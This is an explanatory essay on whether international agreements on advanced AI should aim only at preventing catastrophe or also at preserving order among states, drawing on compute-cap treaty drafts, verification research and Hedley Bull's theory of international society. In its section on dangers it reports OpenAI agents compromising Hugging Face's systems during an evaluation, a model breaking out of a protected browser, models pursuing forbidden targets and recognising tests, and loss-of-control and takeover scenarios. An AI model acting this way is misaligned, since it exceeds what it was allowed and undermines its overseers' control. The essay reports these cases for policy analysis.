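# Minimal and expansive aims for international agreements on advanced AI

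## What international agreements on AI are and who would make them

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between states about how they and the companies under their laws will build and use AI. The highest-stakes proposals concern advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. No treaty yet limits how powerful such a system may become, though researchers have drafted several that would, and governments have signed weaker texts since 2023. It is an open question whether an agreement should aim only to prevent a catastrophe or also try to keep relations among its parties stable.

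Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found recurring reasons for states to make an agreement instead of just regulating their own companies. Harm from AI crosses borders, the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and a government that fears falling behind a rival will be tempted to neglect safety at home.

### Promises without an enforcer

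States have no common government to enforce their agreements the way courts and police enforce contracts within a country. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, but they do not mean chaos. States trade, exchange ambassadors and keep most of their promises, and one school of thought holds that they form a society with its own rules. Still, a state that breaks an agreement faces only the consequences that other states decide to impose.

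The parties themselves have to keep an agreement going. A state may comply because it gains more from the agreement than from its collapse. It may want a reputation for reliability, since a state known to cheat will have more trouble persuading future partners. Or it may expect the others to retaliate if it cheats, by imposing sanctions or dropping their own restraint. Realists, who treat survival as every state's first concern, doubt that such reasons are strong enough when misplaced trust could be fatal. Liberal theorists reply that institutions and repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile even without a world government.

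The history of arms control offers some support for both minimal and expansive aims. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot punish violations itself. Its board reports them to the United Nations Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or resort to force. The United States and China can each veto such measures, so they could not be used against either country. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Concern for its reputation did not stop the United States from leaving that deal in 2018 and reimposing sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran went on complying for a time, but it then retaliated by cutting back its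 compliance step by step.

New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down differently. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine; the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Yet both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Governments can apparently remain interested in an agreement's limits after its procedures have stopped working, although without inspections neither side could easily confirm that the other was keeping its word.

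### Treaties, declarations and understandings

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. Governments normally sign it and then ratify it at home, which in the United States requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A political declaration is also written and public, but it creates no legal duties. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, for instance, more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm through misuse or failures of control.

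Leaders may reach an informal understanding that is never written down. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American account comes from a television interview with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. No written statement issued after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI).

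Making an agreement a legally binding treaty protects it less than one might expect. A major party stopped participating in both the Iran deal, a political commitment that the United States never ratified as a treaty, and New START, which was a ratified treaty. But a treaty does provide a text against which to measure conduct. In January 2023, the US State Department could tell Congress exactly which New START obligations Russia was not meeting, namely the inspections and the meetings of the joint commission. Two governments with only a spoken agreement may not agree on what would count as a breach.

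### Who would negotiate

Any serious limit on advanced AI would need the support of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Each government has grown warier of regulating its own companies for fear of losing ground to the other. The two agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on the subject (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but they had reservations. Bessent told an audience in New York in November that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

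Other states also have a stake in these agreements, and some can influence the supply of chips. Dutch companies build the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories make most of those chips. Many more countries have neither leading AI companies nor chip plants, and would have to accept whatever the larger powers agreed.

The most capable AI systems come from a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. An agreement would govern these companies' conduct, and they know far more about their systems than any government ministry does, but they cannot become parties to a treaty. Each government would have to make a commitment to the others and then bind its own companies through domestic law.

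### Compute and verification

Most drafts limit compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. They usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard case for this choice in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, inspectors can count them, and very few firms can design or manufacture the best ones.

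Another reason is that nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write the ideal rule, which would ban dangerous systems directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats large training runs as a proxy for dangerous systems.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22. An H100, a common high-end AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so sixteen of them running at that speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week (16 × 10^15 operations per second × 6 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 10^22 operations). The same sixteen chips would need nearly two years to reach the banned level, while 1,600 chips would need about a week. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model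 near the state of the art when the treaty was drafted, used about three times the permitted compute in training.

Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The other four focus on verification methods and don't specify a limit. Existing law has used compute thresholds to assign extra duties to some models rather than to limit compute. The European Union's AI Act does this at 10^25 FLOP.

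Any limit on training compute becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given capability. A developer can also transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or adapt an existing model for under one per cent of the original training cost. Systems can gain ability after training by computing for longer before they answer, which a training limit does not restrict. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an emerging view among researchers that training limits still work as a first screen but cannot be the whole regime. The usual remedy is to revise the limit. One of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would do this once a year, and another suggestion is every couple of months. With no authority above states, they must negotiate each revision anew, with all the bargaining that the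 first limit involved.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, inspectors would have to establish that large computing clusters are being used as their owners declare, and that nobody is running an undeclared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined cheat. The technical layers could become more precise, but a cheat could probably still get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems that the paper identifies.

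States care about verification because a state that shows restraint alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. But inspections may also reveal commercial and military secrets; Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposal to verify the convention on those grounds. Even perfect verification would only establish whether states are complying with the agreed terms. Inspectors could prove that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, but the model might still be dangerous.

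### The dangers most often named

Misuse is the danger with the most evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI in cyberattacks. It also found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The review covers evidence only up to December 2025, and capabilities have advanced since. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity on its own scale of danger. A model crosses that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help,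 or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model two days later with restrictions on its advanced cyber abilities, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. These are a company's findings about its own product, though a developer has little obvious reason to overstate a danger that delays its release.

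Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues say this requires systems that are able to escape control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts take the possibility of human extinction seriously, while others think loss of control is implausible. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, but noted that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In later tests that imitated the evaluation, an earlier model without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never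 did. The intrusion falls well short of loss of control, but it shows a system taking harmful actions that no malicious user had requested, which OpenAI now lists beside misuse as a route to severe harm.

The international review has no separate heading for conflict between states, and the evidence for this risk is the thinnest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could begin to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Even without such an error, a government that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming lead in AI may be tempted to strike, or to cut corners on safety, before that happens.

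### One text, two purposes

People who fear different things on this list can sign the same agreement. The Shenzhen understanding, for example, has two versions. Bessent described it as an understanding that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That version is broader, and the passage that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes does not mention the military. Both sides can endorse both statements but may still expect different things to follow.

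Suppose two negotiators sign a treaty that bans training AI models with more than 10^24 FLOP and places inspectors in every large data centre. One signs because she fears a system that nobody can control, the other because he fears that her country will pull ahead and dictate terms to his. Five years later, nobody has trained a forbidden model, but both militaries have filled their data centres with permitted ones and the two countries have twice come close to war. She can call the treaty a success, but he can't, because the two countries are still competing for military advantage.

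They would also have disagreed about the clauses if they had discussed them. If one side exceeded the limit by a tenth with a model that posed no new danger, she might let it pass, but he would see it as a test of whether the limit binds his rival at all. She does not much mind which country is ahead when the ban takes effect, but this is nearly his whole concern, because a ban could freeze the gap in place. Neither can judge whether 10^24 is a good number, or whether the inspectors are looking at the right machines, until they say what the treaty is for.

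## How a minimal aim differs from an expansive one

The aim of an agreement is the outcome its parties use to judge whether it has succeeded. An agreement with a minimal aim succeeds if it prevents a catastrophe from AI, whatever else happens among the states that signed it. Catastrophe here means mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or something worse. An agreement with an expansive aim succeeds only if it also secures order and stability among states and AI developers. Order means that violence has limits, governments keep their promises, possessions are secure and states remain independent. Stability means that no party gains by attacking first or by racing to escape the agreement.

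Suppose states sign an agreement on advanced AI and no catastrophe follows, but one party uses AI to end the independence of the others. It disables their defences, installs governments that obey it, and rules through them. The agreement has succeeded if its aim was minimal, but failed if its aim was expansive.

A negotiator with a minimal aim can deplore the conquest and think that some other agreement should have prevented it, without concluding that this agreement failed. Similarly, a fire code hasn't failed when burglars empty a building that complies with it, though the owner will probably want better locks.

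### Whose aim it is

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wrote the draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's main purpose is to reduce the risk that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity, in a way that lasts and that states can verify. This is a minimal aim. A government with a minimal aim could also accept the preamble of another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), although its wording is broader. The parties would acknowledge the need to avert a catastrophe and to safeguard international peace and security, but that sentence closely follows the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and treaties often include a phrase of this kind. The parties would also resolve to end AI races between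 countries and between companies, on the grounds that races raise the risk of catastrophe.

It is therefore better to apply the test to the parties than to the text. They may give different answers, like the two negotiators who signed one ban for different reasons, and the difference becomes hard to ignore when they have to decide whether to relax the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how a cap on training compute might end. He argues that the signatories must agree on the reason for the cap, as well as the cap itself, to know whether the risks are low enough. They might fear human extinction, the failure of mutual deterrence, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Suppose engineers find a reliable way to control systems far above the cap. A party that feared only loss of control would now raise the cap, but one that feared for its nuclear deterrent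 would have no reason to, and might be more worried because its rival could now use such systems safely.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke surveyed the main arms-control treaties and several environmental ones, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty's goal has been reached.

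### Aim and demands

An agreement can have a minimal aim and still be demanding. The MIRI draft aims only to prevent one catastrophe, but it would stop large training runs worldwide, put most AI chips under monitoring and restrict research, possibly for decades. It would also acknowledge a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if milder measures failed.

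*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes an organisation with much the same aim as MIRI's but far lighter duties. Bayer starts from what she calls "level zero", the danger of an autonomous AI out of control, which would threaten every state. Members would commit to transparency and cooperation on that danger alone, without sharing resources. They would adopt basic safety requirements and a procedure for crises, and the text would not mention human rights or constitutional values. Bayer considers the danger relatively unlikely, while MIRI works from a chance of extinction of around ten per cent and doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

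Expansive aims can also require a little or a lot of governments. In *Part III* of a series on chips that can enforce rules about their own use, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss several ways to preserve the balance of power. One is for states to move all of the most advanced AI development into a shared international project, which they concede is a lot to ask of governments at present. Another is to let each bloc of states switch off much of the others' AI computing power, which would give the weaker blocs leverage.

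A loose pledge of strategic restraint would have an expansive aim but require almost nothing of the countries that signed it. For example, the United States and China could promise not to use AI to seek a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one to impose its will on the other. They would set no cap, admit no inspectors and leave "decisive advantage" undefined. Either government could easily sign such a pledge, but it would succeed only if their whole military relationship stayed stable.

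| | Light demands | Severe demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal aim** | Basic safety standards and a crisis procedure, with no sharing of resources | A worldwide halt to superintelligence, with capped training, monitored chips and restricted research |
| **Expansive aim** | A loose pledge of strategic restraint between rivals, without inspections | A single international project for all of the most advanced AI |

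An agreement can be too weak to achieve its aim. Basic standards might not stop a reckless developer, and a pledge without inspectors might not last through the first crisis. That would be a reason to strengthen the terms, but the aim would stay the same.

### Members, subjects and legal force

The number of members is a poor guide to whether an agreement's aim is minimal or expansive. A minimal aim may require nearly every state to join, because a superintelligence that escapes control in one country endangers them all. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Agreements with expansive aims may have just two members, as did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States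 and the Soviet Union. It restricted missile defences so that neither could hope to strike first and block the other's retaliation.

The number of subjects a text covers also matters little. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, on subjects from chip-making to settling disputes, and all of them support the ban. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, devotes a phase to "Stability", but the institutions in that phase exist mainly to keep rivalry between states from destroying the controls on AI. A government with a minimal aim could also want those institutions as a means to that aim. Elsewhere, the plan leans towards an expansive aim, since it calls for states to reach a stable world through coordination and warns of the dangers of one state imposing a solution on the rest.

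An agreement's legal force is also separate from how expansive its aim is. When Wasil and colleagues compared security agreements, they examined each one's purpose separately from how it was governed and whether any state was suspected of breaking it. Two leaders could express an expansive aim in a spoken sentence, while a treaty ratified by every parliament might address only one kind of accident.

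### Four hard cases

For some agreements, a small failure is a better test of the aim than conquest, because nobody expects them to prevent conquest. An incident hotline, such as the channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026, lets governments warn each other when an AI system misbehaves. No one would blame the hotline for an invasion, so the conquest test seems to show that its aim is minimal. But suppose a drone under AI control strays across a border, nobody calls, and forty soldiers die before both sides stand down. Governments that set up the hotline to deal with runaway systems, or to prevent a nuclear war, could say that it was never meant for border clashes, while those that wanted it to keep their relations steady would say that it had failed.

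A compute cap might serve order by freezing the present ranking of powers, but this depends on what it limits. Aarne and Petrie list caps on training among their ways to preserve the balance of power, since a cap would prevent one state from getting ahead by building ever larger systems. However, if every state faces the same limit on each training run, those behind can catch up to the limit while the leader waits, and MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its draft. A limit on each country's total computing power, set at today's levels, would protect the leader better. Aarne and Petrie point out that even under a limit on training runs, the state with the most chips could use them to speed up its research on algorithms.

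None of these effects shows whether an agreement's aim is minimal or expansive. Suppose the cap holds, nobody builds anything dangerous, and the second-ranked state overtakes the first with better algorithms. If the parties still consider the agreement a success, its aim was minimal. If only the former leader complains, it probably wanted to keep its own advantage rather than preserve order. The aim was expansive if the parties valued the old ranking because it gave nobody a reason to strike or race. A frozen ranking will not always have that effect, since a state stuck near the bottom may decide it has little to lose by breaking out of the agreement.

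A ban on AI control of nuclear launch has a minimal aim, which is to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake and causing mass death. The ban would still have succeeded if one state subdued the others by cyberattack, as long as humans made every launch decision. Aarne and Petrie describe a promise about nuclear weapons with an expansive aim, in which states would agree not to develop technology that undermines one another's nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. They call this a sovereignty guarantee, because a state whose deterrent still works can hope to stay independent. The guarantee would have failed if one state conquered another.

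Governments may also offer benefits only to win signatures. The MIRI draft, for example, suggests that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join. Suppose the benefits stop after ten years, but every state keeps to the limits and no catastrophe occurs. Governments that offered the benefits only to win signatures would consider the agreement a success. The governments that received them may disagree. They may complain that the others broke a promise, which is an appeal to order, or that their people are now poorer, which is an appeal to welfare and goes beyond even an expansive aim.

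### Whether domination is a catastrophe

The test works only if conquest is not itself a catastrophe. If it is, an agreement with a minimal aim also fails when one state subdues the rest, so the test doesn't distinguish the two aims.

In his 2002 philosophy paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom makes whether a conquest counts as an existential disaster depend on how long it lasts. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims could recover. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with an outcome that would end intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A repressive world government that nobody could ever remove would be an existential disaster, even though people would survive under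 it. He adds that a small group could found such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

Later writers disagree about whether domination counts as an existential risk. Much like Bostrom, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats humanity's loss of power as existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to regain what they lost. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, do not include this condition in their summary of the danger, which counts both a state's use of superintelligence in a war for global domination and a superintelligence that makes war for itself as existential risks. MIRI's draft ranks domination lower, grouping extreme concentrations of power with wars and cyberattacks as dangers that humanity can probably survive. But survival is a weaker standard than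 recovery, because people can survive indefinitely under a dictatorship that they cannot remove. The draft also warns elsewhere of permanent authoritarian rule by whoever controls an obedient superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ranking.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how domination could become permanent, even though every past empire has ended. Dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters could desert. A dictator whose officials and soldiers were obedient AI systems would not have this weakness. A country with a temporary lead in technology might also make that lead permanent by taking control of sources of power that nobody had yet exploited.

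*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such an outcome the dominance doctrine. Its proponents argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage will grow by itself. They think the leader could then develop weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences at little risk, and use or threaten to use them to shut down every other AI programme. Proponents of what the paper calls the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but think humans will lose control of the superintelligence, so it matters little which state builds it. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without letting any one country prevail over the others. Domination is therefore a danger only if AI becomes powerful enough to overturn existing deterrents and its owners can control it. Even then, the paper notes, it isn't clear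 that the winning state could keep its own internal affairs stable.

The parties would also have to judge permanence in advance. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys the possible definitions and finds that the concept is still not completely clear. One can judge a disaster by how history actually turns out or by humanity's prospects at the time, and measure those prospects by their expected value or by the potential that remains. Suppose a conquest has a 60 per cent chance of lasting forever, and permanent rule would make the future almost worthless. Humanity loses about 60 per cent of its future's expected value on the day of the conquest, but it may not have lost any potential yet, because a good future is still possible. If only the actual outcome counts, nobody will know for centuries whether the conquest was an existential catastrophe.

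If permanent domination of the world counts as a catastrophe, the minimal aim includes the highest-stakes part of the expansive aim. An agreement would then have to stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage, probably using many of the same clauses as an expansive agreement. Measures against loss of control would not be enough. Aarne and Petrie warn that even if an agreement fully solved that problem, states could still be tempted to strike pre-emptively or rush their own development.

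The minimal aim would not cover a conquest that lasted twelve years or the conquest of a single region, although Bostrom recognises that harm on this scale can be final for the people who suffer it. It also would not cover arms races and near-wars that never ended in mass death. A permanent ruler who governs well is the most awkward case. If one state abolished all the others and then ran the world wisely, it might not curtail humanity's potential, and so might not cause an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. He also writes that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse a failure to act against a major existential risk. Under an expansive aim, the end of independent states would be a failure even if the ruler were kind.

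The test works better if the conquest is temporary. Suppose one state subdues the others for twelve years, and then its empire falls apart without mass death. If the parties say the agreement failed, its aim was expansive, whichever of these definitions of catastrophe they prefer.

### Order, welfare and justice

A minimal aim goes no further than order and stability. It leaves out welfare, which is about how well people live, and justice, which is about whether they get what they are due. Suppose an agreement has held for thirty years. Every state is independent, none fears an attack, and all of them keep their promises. But AI has put half the workers in the poorer member states out of work, and most of the profits go to two countries. The agreement has achieved its minimal aim, even if many people think the result is cruel and unfair.

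Several plans leave these further goals for later. *A Narrow Path* puts "Flourishing" in a separate phase, after safety and stability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists questions about what happens next, including how the global order will change, how to avoid lasting authoritarian rule and, as a separate item, what is morally good for the universe. MIRI suggests that leaders may want to see problems such as unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability solved before they lift the ban. The end of the agreement would then depend partly on order and welfare, although its original purpose was to prevent extinction.

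Bayer gives a practical reason to leave welfare and rights out. Governments choose policies on jobs and freedoms according to their political values, so states that could agree on survival would disagree about those policies. She admits that even survival rests on a value judgement, that human life and civilisation are worth preserving for their own sake. A company, she notes, might prefer a likely profit to protection from an unlikely disaster.

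Order can also conflict with justice. An agreement that secures existing possessions protects whoever already owns the chips, and a state that considers this distribution unfair will resent the agreement. The other parties may offer that state fairer terms to give it less reason to break out of it, but then fairness is a means to stability. Fairness is a separate aim only if they would consider an unfair agreement a failure even if it kept the peace and lasted.

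## Order in a society of states

Most of the vocabulary of the expansive aim comes from Hedley Bull (1932–1985), an Australian scholar of international relations. His widow, Mary Bull, recalls in *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008) that as a student in Sydney he took from the philosopher John Anderson the idea that every society contains rival interests, and that a government's main job is to find compromises that serve what people have in common. *The Anarchical Society* (Bull, 1977) asks how states can have order among themselves when there is no government above them to do that job. Bull also knew the question from practice, having headed the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit in the 1960s.

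### System and society

Bull distinguished order from mere pattern. Books in a row form a pattern, but a reader who wants a particular title needs them arranged by author or subject. Order in social life is likewise an arrangement that serves certain goals. Bull thought every society pursues at least three such goals: limiting violence, ensuring that people keep their promises, and making possession secure. People who could count on none of these would hardly have a society.

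In Bull's terms, states form a system when they have enough contact, and affect one another's decisions enough, that each must take the others into account. They form a society when they also recognise some common interests and values, consider themselves bound by common rules, and take part in common institutions. China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire fought and traded with European powers long before the two sides accepted common rules, so during that time they belonged to the same system but not yet to the same society.

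A system of states can be peaceful without being a society. Two empires may avoid war for decades because each knows the other's army is too strong. But if one attacks, or imprisons the other's envoy, it has broken no rule that either had accepted. In a society of states, third parties will understand the victim's complaint and may act on it.

Bull thought that states live only partly by rules. He saw three elements in world politics and named each after a philosopher. The Hobbesian element, after Thomas Hobbes, is the struggle for power among states. The Kantian element, after Immanuel Kant, consists of the loyalties and quarrels between people that cross borders. The Grotian element, after the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, is the society of states, in which states trade and negotiate under common rules. All three are always present, though one may dominate in a given period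 or region. Bull based his case for the society of states on what governments had done and agreed to, more than on what would be rational for them to do.

### Why peace ranks below independence

Bull defined international order as a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of the society of states, and he ranked the preservation of that society first among those goals. States have wanted to remain the main form of political organisation in the world, and have resisted anyone who tried to replace them with a universal empire, as Napoleon did. They have also resisted other kinds of rivals, such as popes who claimed authority over kings.

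The independence of individual states comes next, even though it is what each government mainly hopes to get from belonging to the society. It ranks lower because the great powers regard themselves as guardians of the whole society and have repeatedly let smaller members disappear to preserve it. The number of states in Europe fell steadily between 1648 and 1815.

Peace ranks below both. Bull used the word to mean that member states are normally not at war, and that they go to war only in special circumstances and on principles that the others generally accept. He did not mean a permanent end to war. He ranked peace third because states have treated it that way. They have considered it right to fight a power that threatened to conquer everyone, and have always claimed a right to fight in self-defence. They have preferred war to the lasting peace that a conqueror might bring by abolishing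 all other states.

Finally, the society of states shares the three goals of all social life. States limit violence by claiming a monopoly on it, by protecting one another's diplomats and by accepting laws of war. They uphold promises through the principle that treaties bind those who sign them. They secure possession by recognising one another's sovereignty, meaning each government's supreme authority over its own territory.

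The ranking describes past practice, and nuclear weapons have made it harder to follow. A nuclear war could destroy most of the states it was meant to save, so a government that puts the society of states first has a strong reason to avoid one. Peace between nuclear powers then becomes a condition for the goals ranked above it. It does not replace those goals, because several governments threaten nuclear war to protect their independence.

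### The five institutions, and Poland

States pursue these goals through institutions, by which Bull meant settled habits and practices rather than organisations. He named five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. A critical essay published by E-International Relations calls his chapters on them highly derivative of Martin Wight, an older colleague, and argues that the book's original contribution is in its opening chapters on order. Even if that is right, the institutions connect his theory to what governments do.

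A balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dictate to the rest. Bull held that its chief purpose is to preserve the system of states, and that peace is secondary. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, points out that the balance of power has a privileged place among the five institutions because it creates the conditions in which the other four can work. A state that could dictate to everyone would have little reason to negotiate or to obey laws it disliked.

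International law sets out which states are members of the society and which rules apply to them. It also helps secure compliance, since a government can more easily rally others against a breach if the rule is already written down. Diplomacy lets governments communicate, bargain and gather information about each other. It also reduces friction, and the mere presence of ambassadors signals that each side accepts the other as a member.

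Bull included war because he regarded it as a means by which states have enforced the law and stopped would-be conquerors, as well as a threat they have to contain. The great powers manage relations with one another to prevent crises and keep wars limited. They also use their local dominance to keep smaller states in line, and often leave each other free to do so in separate spheres of influence. Bull thought they could play this role only if other states broadly accepted their special rights, so great-power status depends on recognition as well as military power.

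Poland shows how badly a member can fare under these institutions. In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russian gains along the Danube would upset the balance between them. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Austria and Prussia would instead each take land from Poland, a weak neighbour that had attacked none of them. Poland lost almost a third of its territory. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what was left. Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

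This happened in the eighteenth century. *The eighteenth century international system* quotes the historian M. S. Anderson's judgment that governments then accepted the balance of power as a guide more generally than at any time before or since. Bull accepted that the principle must look brutal to a state sacrificed to it. But he thought that if strong states were going to expand at the expense of weak ones, it was better for international order if they did so without a general war among themselves. In 1772 the balance and the peace between three great powers survived, but Poland lost its independence and possessions, and several treaties were broken, even though protecting these is also a goal of order.

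The bargain may not have been good even for order. Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, argued that the competitive politics of balance and compensation kept producing wars in the eighteenth century. He thought Europe became more stable after 1815 because the great powers accepted shared restraints, not because they balanced power better. If he is right, Poland's neighbours were following a practice that endangered them too. Bull's theory can accommodate this, since he also counted restraint among the great powers as an institution, but Schroeder's argument makes the sacrifice of a member much harder to defend.

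### Pluralists and solidarists

In a 1966 essay, "The Grotian Conception of International Society", Bull named the two main views of how much a society of states can agree on. Solidarists believe that states are, or could become, united enough to enforce the law together. Pluralists believe that states can agree only on certain minimum purposes, which do not include joint enforcement. Bull took Grotius as the model solidarist and Lassa Oppenheim, a jurist who wrote in the early twentieth century, as the model pluralist, and compared them on three questions.

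| | Grotius (solidarist) | Oppenheim (pluralist) |
|---|---|---|
| **When may a state go to war?** | Only for a just cause, in effect to enforce the law | When it decides to, since the law governs only how it fights |
| **Where does the law come from?** | Natural law as well as custom and treaties | Custom and treaties that states have accepted |
| **Who belongs to international society?** | In the end, all human beings | States |

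Bull sided with the pluralists, at least for his own time. He argued that if war is treated as policing, each side will claim to be enforcing the law and see less reason to grant its enemy the protection of the laws of war. Neutral countries will also come under pressure to take sides. He feared that rules that assumed more unity than states had would undermine the modest rules they did keep.

When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members of the League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy. The sanctions failed to save Ethiopia, and the quarrel helped to push Italy towards Germany when Britain and France wanted it as an ally. A pluralist can say that trying to enforce the law damaged the balance of power and achieved nothing. A solidarist can answer that the League never cut off Italy's oil, so the episode is a poor test of what determined enforcement could do.

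Since then the argument has mostly been about human rights. Williams, in *Pluralism, solidarism and the emergence of world society in English School theory*, traces the disagreement to ethical diversity. (The English School is the usual name for the tradition that Bull and Wight began.) Pluralists hold that people do not agree on what a good life is, and perhaps never will. Williams takes an account of how states came to live with this from David Blaney and Naeem Inayatullah. In their account, the settlement reached at Westphalia in 1648, after decades of religious war, left each ruler to deal with religious disagreement within their own borders, and outsiders were to stay out. They call this a deferral because it put aside the question of which faith was true without answering it.

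Robert Jackson, the most thorough of the later pluralists, defended the arrangement in *The Global Covenant* (2000). He argued that governments that weaken the rule against intervention to spread human rights or democracy risk conflict with states that do not accept those ideas. He applied this argument to the wars in Yugoslavia and concluded that, if one had to choose, unity among the great powers mattered far more than humanitarian protection there.

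Nicholas Wheeler published the main solidarist reply, *Saving Strangers*, in the same year. He compared interventions that had ended mass killing. India stopped the slaughter in East Pakistan in 1971, and Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia in 1979, but both governments relied mainly on claims of self-defence, and many other governments condemned them anyway. In the 1990s Western governments openly cited humanitarian reasons for intervening in northern Iraq, Somalia and Kosovo, and the United Nations Security Council authorised the use of force in Somalia. Wheeler inferred that states had come to accept a limited right to rescue people from extreme abuse. His cases show that governments had begun to accept this justification, but they are weaker evidence that governments will make the sacrifices needed to act on it, since the Security Council did not stop the genocide in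 Rwanda in 1994.

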